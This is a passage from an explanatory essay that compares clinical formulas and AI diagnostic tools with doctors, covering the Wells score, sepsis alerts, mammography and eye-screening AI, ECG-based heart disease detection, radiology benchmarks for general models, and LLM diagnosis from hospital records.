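| Pulse above 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Finger sensor |
| Recent surgery or immobility | 1.5 | 1.5 | Surgeon's letter |
| Previous clot in a leg or lung | 1.5 | 0 | Record and history |
| Coughing up blood | 1 | 0 | History |
| Active cancer | 1 | 0 | Record and history |
| Signs of a clot in the leg | 3 | 0 | Examination |
| Clot likelier than any other diagnosis | 3 | 0 or 3 | Doctor's judgement |
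| Total | 12.5 | 3 or 6 | |

Mrs Dale's doctor didn't think a clot was the most likely cause, so the last item adds no points and the total is 3. Her raised D-dimer led to a scan anyway. If it had been 500, below her cut-off of 620, the doctor would have ruled out a clot without a scan. But if the doctor had judged a clot the most likely cause, Mrs Dale would have scored 6 and gone straight to a scan, even with the same pulse and the same knee.

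Nearly half the available points depend on examining the patient or on the doctor's opinion. The formula limits the effect of that opinion, because its three points can't put a patient in the "likely" group without at least one other item. But anything that biases the doctor's judgement also affects the score. If the nurse's mention of heart failure makes her think less about clots, the total comes out three points lower and still looks objective. A program that calculates the Wells score perfectly therefore still needs somebody to do the bedside task first.

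### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the most famous objection to formulas. In Recht's retelling, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a statistical table predicts that he will go this Friday. But anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict that he won't. The broken leg is too rare an event for the table to include, even though it overrides everything in the table.

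One such fact is that Mrs Dale stopped taking her blood thinners after five days instead of finishing the month. Her doctor could take this into account, but the Wells score can't because it has no item for blood thinners.

Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such things. He proposed counting how often they are right when they claim that a patient is an exception, and ignoring them if the formula has the better record. "Always the actuary will have the final word," he wrote. People tend to see more exceptions than there are. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, which Grove and Meehl describe, college counsellors predicted the grades of new students. They had interviewed each student and read an eight-page form about the student's life, along with personality and aptitude tests. An equation using only one test score and the student's high-school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors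 did, and men's grades better.

The Leeds trial gives some medical evidence. Eight patients had conditions that were not on the program's list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst or a ruptured blood clot around the spleen. The program was bound to get all eight wrong, so these were the patients for whom human flexibility should have counted most. The senior clinicians diagnosed one of them correctly. (A wrong label can still do some good. They thought three of the eight had appendicitis, which would normally lead to an operation anyway.)

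The published totals also show roughly what would have happened if the senior clinicians had overruled the program whenever they disagreed with it. The program was wrong about 25 patients, and the clinicians were also wrong about at least seven of those, so they could have corrected it at most 18 times. Even if they had corrected it all 18 times, they were right about 37 fewer patients overall, so they would have replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one 55 times, about three times as often.

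This is only an indirect test, because the clinicians never saw the program's answers. Doctors who saw them might overrule the program only when they were sure, and be right more often.

### Why accurate formulas spread slowly

The Leeds program needed a completed form for every patient. For two of the 304 patients, the clinicians couldn't agree on which findings to enter, and the researchers counted both cases as failures of the system. The program made 37 more correct diagnoses than the senior clinicians, or about one more for every eight patients. That is a large gain for a hospital, but a busy doctor would see no benefit from about seven of every eight forms. The program also covered only one complaint, so a breathless patient would have needed a different program and form.

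Many clinicians also disliked the idea. Grove and Meehl report that Meehl's book caused them considerable anxiety, and that most professionals still relied on their own judgement after 66 years of contrary evidence. Some misread Meehl as wanting to abolish clinicians, although he thought them indispensable for open-ended questions. Others objected that every patient is unique, so statistics about other people can't apply. Recht quotes the epidemiologist Bradford Hill, who replied in 1952 that if this were true, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be useless too.

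Some of the resistance was reasonable. Recht points out that formulas go out of date as patients and treatments change. Medical risk scores can stay the same for decades, whereas technology companies constantly retrain their formulas. He also worries that doctors who defer to formulas all day will lose their skill, leaving nobody well placed to notice when a formula has stopped working.

### Sepsis alerts

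Electronic records seemed to remove the problem of data entry. A formula could now read the pulse, temperature and blood results directly and recalculate every few minutes. Detecting sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, was an obvious use because sepsis is dangerous and its early signs are scattered across many measurements. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour of delay in treatment was associated with a 4% rise in mortality.

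In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells hospital record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model was a fairly traditional weighted formula. Such models are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent tests with 922,754 patients and found 0.65. In the best-known independent test, which a University of Michigan team published in 2021, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

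Every input was digital, so by the first premise of the forecast this should have been easy. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests some reasons for the failure. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the formula's output partly repeated their own suspicion. The same is true of the Wells score, but there a line on the form makes it obvious. Epic had also trained the model on outcome labels that didn't match clinical definitions of sepsis, and the model transferred poorly between hospitals.

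Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital system tunes it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the original. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version was better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

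The model still raises many false alarms. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis. With the alert level set to catch 60% of them, the model would flag about 25 and miss 16. It would also flag about 163 patients who never developed sepsis, so only 13% of flagged patients would have the condition. Even in Cleveland, where the model best separated patients with sepsis from those without, four in five flagged patients did not develop it, because the condition was so rare there.

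These figures complicate the claim that doctors override too often. Only 2 to 4% of the individual high scores were followed by the onset of sepsis within four hours, so a doctor who dismisses any one of them will nearly always be correct. The danger is that she stops looking at the alerts, so Wong and colleagues recommend suppressing repeats.

When the model caught a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before doctors first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, which is early enough to be useful. However, the study left out 10 to 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. A nurse or doctor has to recognise those patients when they arrive. A related weakness is that the definition of sepsis requires somebody to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If nobody suspected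 an infection, the patient counted as not having sepsis, and an alarm from the model would have counted as a false positive.

*An artificial intelligence (AI) tool achieved high diagnostic accuracy* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Bhargava and colleagues of a newer tool that accurately identified sepsis on arrival, though only in adults already suspected of having an infection. In May 2026 Bayesian Health announced the first clearance by the FDA, the American regulator, for an AI system that monitors patients continuously for sepsis (Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*). Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026) reports a study of COMPOSER, a system at UC San Diego Health that tracks more than 150 variables per patient. The study covered just over 6,200 people with sepsis, and the proportion who died in hospital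 was about a sixth lower (17%) when the system was in use, though other changes in the hospital's care could explain part of that difference.

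## Reading images and heart traces

The Leeds program and the sepsis models worked from findings that a person or an analyser had already reduced to a few numbers. A scan contains millions of numbers, one for the brightness of each point, none of which means anything on its own. An image classifier has to derive a finding, such as a clot, from them. If machines overtake doctors first at tasks that use objective data, they should have done so by now with scans and heart traces.

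### How developers train and test a classifier

Suppose a team wants a program that finds clots like Mrs Dale's. The team collects 10,000 lung scans and labels each one 1 if there is a clot and 0 if there isn't. Then it sets aside the scans of some patients for a final test.

The program is a long series of multiplications and additions that ends in a score between 0 and 1. The score depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random, so the first scores are worthless. A training procedure measures how wrong each one is. A common formula, with y for the label and p for the score, is

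loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

For a scan with a clot, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.3, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The procedure calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in that direction and moves on to the next batch of scans. After many thousands of rounds, the scores mostly match the labels, even though no one has described a clot to the program.

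A program with so many weights can memorise its training scans, so only tests on patients left out of training show what it has learned. The team has to put all of a patient's scans in either the training set or the test set, because a program trained on one scan might do well on another from the same patient by recognising her ribs.

Next the team chooses a threshold, the score at which the program raises an alarm. These invented results for 1,000 scans, 100 of them with a clot, show the trade between missed disease and false alarms:

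| Alarm at a score of | Clots found | Clots missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or more | 98 | 2 | 270 |
| 0.3 or more | 92 | 8 | 90 |
| 0.7 or more | 75 | 25 | 18 |

All three rows describe the same program, with the same AUROC. The choice between them depends on how harmful a missed clot is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is M times as bad, the program should raise an alarm whenever the chance of a clot is above 1/(1 + M). When a miss is 19 times as bad, that means any chance above 5%. This rule works only if the program is calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.05 corresponds to a 5% chance of a clot, and many classifiers are not. The team should also test the program at hospitals that supplied none of the training scans.

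### Mammograms in Sweden

The best evidence that such a program helps in practice comes from breast screening. In Europe, two radiologists usually read every mammogram, but breast radiologists are in short supply, according to Lund University. Its researchers ran the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so a radiologist still looked at every image.

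*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and left radiologists with 44% less reading to do. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the patient, so finding more is not automatically good. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

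*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could easily explain the difference, which is about 11 women in a group of 53,000. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%. The results were compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so AI support met this criterion, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 compared with 48.

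Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures follow almost exactly from the cancer rates, since 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) is 80.5%. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have reached 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The cancer prevention panel regards finding these as a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a cancer that would never have caused harm could look like that too, and nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die.

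MASAI also did not show what the program could do by itself. Some cancers leave little to find on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers, and the radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 31%. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, against 45.0% before. The update therefore improved the program's agreement with radiologists but not its detection of the cancers they miss. Several competing programs have nearly the same AUROC, about 0.92 to 0.93, which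 may be close to the highest that a mammogram allows.

### Eye screening without a doctor

Screening for diabetic eye disease went further by removing the human reader. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular photographs of the back of the eye. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first program in any field of medicine that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The result is a recommendation either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year.

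In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested a program that reads retinal photographs. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care clinics. The program's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, and it could give a result for 96% of the patients. Expert graders set the reference standard using wider photographs and a cross-sectional scan of the retina, neither of which the program had.

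If 100 people in 1,000 had the disease, a program with these figures would find 87, miss 13 and refer 84 people unnecessarily. Those numbers are unspectacular for a machine working alone, and they would be unacceptable for detecting a clot like Mrs Dale's. They are tolerable here because the disease usually develops over years, most of the 13 missed will have another test in twelve months, and a false alarm leads to one visit to a specialist.

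The larger benefit may be that more people have the test. In the ACCESS trial (Wolf and colleagues, 2024), all the young people offered an AI eye test during their diabetes appointment completed it. Among those given education and a referral to an eye specialist, 22% had an eye examination within six months. The trial was small, with 164 participants, but such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI didn't have to be more accurate than a specialist to be useful, because most of the comparison group had no eye examination in that time.

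### Heart disease that cardiologists can't see in the trace

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to find abnormal rhythms, blocked arteries and old heart attacks. To find structural heart disease, such as a narrowed valve or a weak heart muscle, they need an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs more and requires a skilled operator. In Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*, Columbia University cardiologist Pierre Elias recalls being taught in medical school that an ECG cannot detect structural disease.

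Elias and colleagues built EchoNext, a program that detects structural heart disease from ECGs. They trained it on more than 1.2 million ECGs, each paired with an echocardiogram of the same patient. The labels came from the echocardiograms, so the program could learn from patterns in the ECG that no doctor had noticed. Hospitals already hold many such pairs. A Yale team trained a similar program for the simple trace a wristwatch records, matching 194,551 ECGs with the written reports on the patients' echocardiograms, according to sciencenews.dk's *AI may reveal hidden heart disease through a simple wrist-style ECG*.

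Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review that Elias co-wrote, describe a test in which 13 cardiologists judged 150 ECGs, first unaided and then with EchoNext's score in front of them:

| Reader | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists | 64.0% | 61.1% | 66.1% |
| Cardiologists shown EchoNext's score | 69.2% | 64.7% | 72.4% |
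| EchoNext | 77.3% | 72.6% | 80.7% |

These figures imply that about 42% of the traces came from people with structural disease. Answering "no" every time would therefore have been correct for about 58% of traces, and the unaided cardiologists did only a little better. They were attempting a task they had been taught was impossible, without the history or examination they normally rely on. The result shows that the trace contains information cardiologists can't extract, but it provides little evidence about whether EchoNext beats them at their usual work.

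The researchers also ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without telling their doctors. It rated 9% as high-risk. Over the following year, 55% of the high-risk patients had an echocardiogram anyway, and nearly three-quarters of those scans showed structural disease. Columbia DBMI estimates that scanning the other high-risk patients might have found about 2,000 more cases. That assumes the unscanned patients were just as likely to be ill, which seems optimistic, since their doctors had seen no reason to scan them.

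Randomised trials show that doctors diagnose more cases when they are given the AI result. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pooled three trials with 37,467 patients in the United States, Taiwan and Nigeria. The programs looked for a heart that pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors who received the AI result made about 36% more new diagnoses, or one extra for every 204 patients screened. In the two trials where doctors chose whom to scan, they ordered hardly any more echocardiograms, so they seem to have chosen patients better. Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as high in their text but low in their table. The lower rating is easier to defend, because the doctors knew which patients had an AI result and the trials defined the disease differently.

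Abbaoui and colleagues point out that this kind of screening has not yet improved patient outcomes. Earlier treatment helps in at least one structural heart disease, a narrowed aortic valve, so a benefit is plausible. But a trial would have to follow many people for years to show it.

### Matching readers, beating them and seeing more than they can

IDx-DR roughly matched expert graders, which was enough to let it work alone. The clearest recent example of AI going further and beating human readers is DAMO RADAR, a program from the Chinese company Alibaba and a hospital in Hangzhou that checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions. In September 2026 the journal *Science* published a comparison with 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals. RADAR was more accurate on average than 23 of them and less accurate than the other three, all senior, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了*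 (2026).

EchoNext differed from both by extracting information that no human reader can get from the same trace. PANDA, an earlier program from Alibaba, did so too. It looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without dye, where radiologists can hardly see it and do not normally look for it. In the records of 20,530 patients, it found 31 abnormalities that doctors had missed. Both programs add a new test rather than take over a reader's existing work, and somebody has to follow up the alarms.

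How much a test can show about a program's accuracy depends on who decided the right answers. Suppose three radiologists each read scans with 90% accuracy, make their mistakes independently and settle each label by majority vote. The vote is right 97.2% of the time. A program that always matches the vote scores 100% and beats each radiologist, even though it misreads 2.8% of the scans. A program that read every scan correctly would score only 97.2%, because the researchers would count its corrections as errors. The vote is less accurate if the radiologists tend to make the same mistakes.

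Testing a program against a panel can therefore show at most that it does the panel's job. That is a reasonable definition of mastery when doctors would have treated the patient on the panel's opinion anyway. To show that the program is more accurate than the panel, researchers need a standard independent of the readings, such as an echocardiogram, tissue under a microscope or a cancer that appears later. RADAR did well on such a test, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.98 for four cancers confirmed by tissue samples.

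Even an outside standard can be applied too early to show a disease. Abbaoui and colleagues describe a program that checks ECGs for signs of a narrowed aortic valve. The researchers recorded a false positive when the program flagged a patient whose echocardiogram was normal. Over the next 15 years, those patients developed a narrowed valve at about twice the rate of patients whom the program had correctly cleared, so some of the false positives may have been early detections.

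### New hospitals and misleading cues

A classifier learns whatever features separate the labels in its training images, even features unrelated to disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018) is the best-known demonstration. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a program on chest X-rays from two American sources. About a third of the X-rays from one source showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The program's AUROC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same sources, but 0.82 on X-rays from a third hospital system.

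The researchers found that a classifier could tell which source an X-ray came from almost perfectly. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone would have reached an AUROC of 0.86. The test on familiar hospitals couldn't reveal reliance on this cue, because the cue was just as useful there.

Programs trained on more varied data often lose less accuracy at new hospitals. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* reports that one ECG program for an inherited thickening of the heart muscle had an AUROC of 0.96 at first and 0.92 in Bern, Oxford and Seoul. RADAR's average fell only from 0.913 to about 0.895 at eight outside centres. Its developers had found that programs looking at the whole abdomen at once tended to take shortcuts and miss the important abnormality, so they copied the way radiologists work and made RADAR compare each organ with the sentences about that organ in past reports.

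A small drop in average performance can also hide a larger drop for one disease. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested a public version of EchoNext on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. The AUROC for structural disease as a whole was 0.79, compared with 0.82 on the developers' test data. It didn't change for a leaking mitral valve, but it fell from 0.86 to 0.78 for a narrowed aortic valve.

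Calibration was much worse. The program gave the Boston patients an average score of 40% for a narrowed aortic valve, but only 5% of them had one. A doctor who took the score literally would have scanned nearly everyone. The scores were also too high on the developers' own data, so the change of hospital didn't cause the problem. Otabor and colleagues largely fixed it by multiplying the odds in each score by the odds of the disease in the training data. If 5% of training patients had the disease, their odds were 1 to 19. A score of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, and the product is 2 to 57, or about 3%. The correction makes the threshold rule usable, and it doesn't change the AUROC because the patients stay in the same order.

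Other failures come from the conditions in which a program is used rather than from its weights. Google's eye-screening program required sharp photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues found in 2020 that it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images after 11 Thai clinics began using it. Some nurses took the pictures in rooms they couldn't darken. Patients whose photographs failed had to travel to a specialist even if their eyes were healthy.

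### General models on hard scans

A general LLM that accepts pictures can attempt any scan and explain its answer in words, but it is usually less precise than a program built for one kind of image or trace. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026) describes this as a long-standing dilemma and has built a system that combines the two types. A study that *ClinEdge* (2026) cites found that general models did worse on children's wrist fractures than a classifier trained for the job.

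Progress has been fast, so scores go out of date within months. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, September 2025) introduced a test of 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83% right and the best general model 30%. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 51%, more than the 45% that radiologists in training had scored, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

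The 2026 version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also measures whether a model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Models and radiologists rate their confidence in each answer. A correct answer earns points in proportion to that confidence, a wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. If an answer has probability p of being right and s points at stake, its expected score is s × (2p − 1), so answering beats "I don't know" only when p is above one half.

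The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 989 out of a possible 2,000 points, while the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would get those scores by being right about 75% and 69% of the time. On plain accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro came first among the models and nearly equalled the radiologists, so most of the remaining gap seems to come from confident wrong answers. Surprisingly, models trained specially for medicine were among the worst in this respect, as they tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong.

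Newer versions of the leading models have been released since then, so the gap may already be smaller. The RadLE team also picks cases that radiologists find difficult, so the test is a poor guide to performance on everyday scans. Rankings also change from one set of cases to another. Gemini 3 Pro got 22% of the 679 radiology cases right in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), while GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, got 31%.

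The order of mastery differs between specialised and general programs. IDx-DR, a specialised program, was reading retinal photographs on its own in 2018, years before LLMs could diagnose from a written case, which counts against applying Moravec's argument to scans. General models learned language first and have had more difficulty with pictures, which is closer to what his argument implies.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

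In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these programs, said people should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hinton's prediction about skill has come partly true, but late. Ten years on, a program can beat most radiologists in a test on abdominal CT scans, while general models remain somewhat behind on hard cases. His advice about training was wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 and that demand is growing. Demand would have fallen if hospitals had been able to do without radiologists, whereas high pay alone might only reflect a limited supply, since training takes many years. Hinton has since retreated from the prediction, and The Decoder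 attributes his mistake to reducing the profession to image analysis.

A radiologist also decides which scan will answer the referring doctor's question, compares it with old ones, discusses unclear results with colleagues, takes tissue samples with a needle and accepts legal responsibility for the report. Some of these tasks involve medical records and others take place at the bedside. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points to a shortage of 600 imaging staff in the San Francisco Bay Area. Those are technicians, who position patients and run the scanners, so the shortage doesn't test Hinton's forecast about radiologists, but it does show how much human work goes into producing the images.

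Faster reading doesn't necessarily reduce the number of radiologists needed either. Radiologists in the *Science* study read scans about 31% faster with RADAR's help. If reading takes up 60% of a radiologist's day, that frees about 18% of the day, and a hospital whose workload grows by 5% a year would use up the gain in about four years. Programs that find disease nobody was looking for add to the workload. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* similarly distinguishes between the tasks within a job and the job itself for work in general.

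Radiologists may still lose much of their scan-reading work. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, sees little reason for them to keep doing tasks a machine does reliably, but argues that nobody can safely delegate a task without knowing it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. On that view, hospitals must keep teaching people to read scans even where programs read them better. The argument weakens as programs improve, because fewer of a supervisor's corrections will be right. In diabetic eye screening, the FDA has already accepted a machine's reading with no clinician checking the image.

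## Diagnosing from the patient's record

The radiologist's description of the clot on Mrs Dale's scan goes into her notes, along with the surgeon's letter, the nurse's entry and years of older paperwork. Reaching a diagnosis from these notes is the second task in the forecast. LLMs can read the whole record, whereas older programs could use its numbers and codes but understood little of the prose, where doctors put most of their reasoning.

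### Finding a fact and knowing what it means

A vignette of Mrs Dale's case would take about five lines, but her chart is much harder to use. The medication list still includes the blood thinners she stopped taking, because nobody cancelled the prescription, and the knee operation is one line among forty pages of nursing checks. Someone writing a vignette would already have left out irrelevant material, such as the dermatology letter from 2019. A good score on vignettes therefore doesn't show whether a program could have made that selection itself.

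LLMs are now good at finding facts in a patient's chart. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on Finnish patient records of about 1,400 to 27,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, answered 96.4% of questions correctly for the shortest quarter of the records and 93.8% for the longest. Another model fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longest records exceeded the amount of text it could process. Llama's small decline may not be due to length, since the long records belonged to different patients and came with different questions.

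Using the facts in a patient's record is harder than finding them. In *EHRStruct* (2025), which tested models on tables from patient records, Google's Gemini 2.5 scored as high as 97% on tasks that needed only the data provided, though as low as 36% on one of them. On four tasks that also needed medical knowledge, its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. These low scores don't prove that the model reasoned poorly, because the tables may not have held enough information for anyone to do much better. Finding out would require a comparison with doctors who read the same records.

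### Raw hospital data in 2024 and 2026

In the first large comparison of this kind, the models were less accurate than the doctors. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 2,400 patients who had come to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with abdominal pain. All of them had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflammation of small pouches in the bowel). Four hospital doctors and five models diagnosed the same 80 patients, given all the relevant information. The most senior doctor was right in 92.5% of cases and the less experienced ones in 87.5% on average. The models, all built on Meta's Llama 2, were 16 to 25 percentage points behind the doctors.

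When three of the models were given a laboratory result with its normal range, even the best recognised only 77% of the high values as high. More information often made the diagnoses worse. Llama 2 Chat identified 18.5 percentage points more of the inflamed gallbladders when it was given only the scan reports than when it was given all the information. Changing the order of the examination, blood tests and scans changed its accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 percentage points. To get the best results, a doctor would have had to guess the disease before choosing which facts to give the model and in what order.

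Hager and colleagues couldn't test GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, because their data terms barred them from sending the data to outside companies. Their results are accurate for the models they tested at the time, but people still quote them as if they described LLMs in general.

Two studies from 2026 used records from the same hospital. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that runs on an existing LLM and keeps written lessons from earlier cases. It was right in 90.4% of the cases on Hager's 80-patient test, where the doctors had averaged 88.8%, even though it had to ask for each finding and the doctors had received everything at the start. But the doctors' answers came from the earlier study, and the 1.6-point difference amounts to about one patient in 80, so we can conclude at most that the program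 matched the doctors.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 546 admissions and 12 diseases. Three LLMs diagnosed 86.1%, 89.9% and 91.7% of cases correctly, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scoring highest. In an earlier study, four physicians had correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 admissions from a partly overlapping set. The paper's own program, Decision2Care, scored 86.5%, or 84.6% when adjusted to the physicians' mix of diseases. Rewording the questions, reordering the options or reformatting the record changed its accuracy by no more than about two points, making it much steadier than the models of 2024.

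The averages overstate how well the models diagnose across diseases, because half of the admissions were for appendicitis or an inflamed gallbladder. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 99% of the appendicitis cases, 53% of the pneumonias and 40% of the bleeds around the brain, although only seven patients had a bleed. If each disease counts equally, its score drops from 91.7% to about 82%. In 2024, a medical version of Llama 2 recorded most inflamed gallbladders simply as gallstones, and the same mistake still accounted for 103 of Decision2Care's 144 wrong answers about that disease.

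### Second opinions on emergency patients

The study that drew the most attention also took place at Beth Israel. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues posted their first results in December 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. *Science* published the final version in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They tested two closely related OpenAI models from 2024, o1-preview on vignettes and o1 on real patients.

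The hardest vignettes were 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which presents difficult real cases as puzzles for experts. The model listed the correct diagnosis among its possibilities in 78.3% of them and ranked it first in 52%. Because the journal had published the cases, the model might have seen some of the answers in training. It listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases that appeared before its training data ended and 73.5% of later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the percentages imply that there were only 34 later cases, so this comparison could have missed a modest benefit from memory.

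On five other vignettes about what to do next for a patient, the model earned a median of 89% of the available points, while physicians using their usual reference works had earned 34% in an earlier study. This became the most quoted result. The model's advantage was less clear on other tests. On six previously unpublished cases, it scored 97% and physicians 74%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. On another set, it was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses most dangerous to miss.

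For the emergency experiment, the researchers randomly picked patients admitted to a medical ward or intensive care during a two-week period. They cut each record off at three points: triage, when a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs a doctor; the end of the emergency doctor's assessment; and admission. At each point, o1 and two experienced internists read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses.

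Two other physicians, both among the study's authors, read the whole record including later visits and settled on the true diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written each one. To make that possible, a program had stripped the lists down to bare disease names and spelled out the abbreviations. The disguise worked well, since one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. A list passed if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it. These are the final results for 76 patients, with the number of patients in brackets:

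| Record available up to | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

In the preprint, which covered 79 patients, everyone scored slightly lower. The model scored 65.8%, 69.6% and 79.7% at the three points, and the better physician scored 54.4%, 60.8% and 75.9%. In the final version, the model's lead was statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission. OpenAI has replaced o1 several times since, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well, so a current model would probably score higher than the table shows.

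### Why the model led by most at triage

At triage, the model was right about nine more patients than the better physician. By admission, its lead had shrunk to two patients. One likely reason is that a triage record contains little besides age, sex, complaint, pulse, blood pressure and a nurse's note, so the best list of diagnoses depends mainly on how common each disease is among people who arrive with that complaint. Programs have used these base rates better than doctors since the Leeds trial. Brodeur and colleagues did not test this explanation.

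A second reason is that the later records contained more of the answer. At admission, the text included the ward team's assessment and plan, so a reader could score well by agreeing with them. This helped the physicians catch up with the model. The two physicians correctly diagnosed 18 and 15 more patients at admission than at triage, while the model correctly diagnosed 11 more.

Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, gives a third reason in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (Panthagani, 2026). Panthagani points out that the physicians were specialists in internal medicine, who seldom see patients at triage, and that they did about as well as the model at the one stage that is part of their daily work. Emergency doctors' first job is to exclude whatever might kill the patient, so for chest pain they rightly list a heart attack ahead of heartburn even when heartburn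 is more likely. On this scoring they would lose marks for that order.

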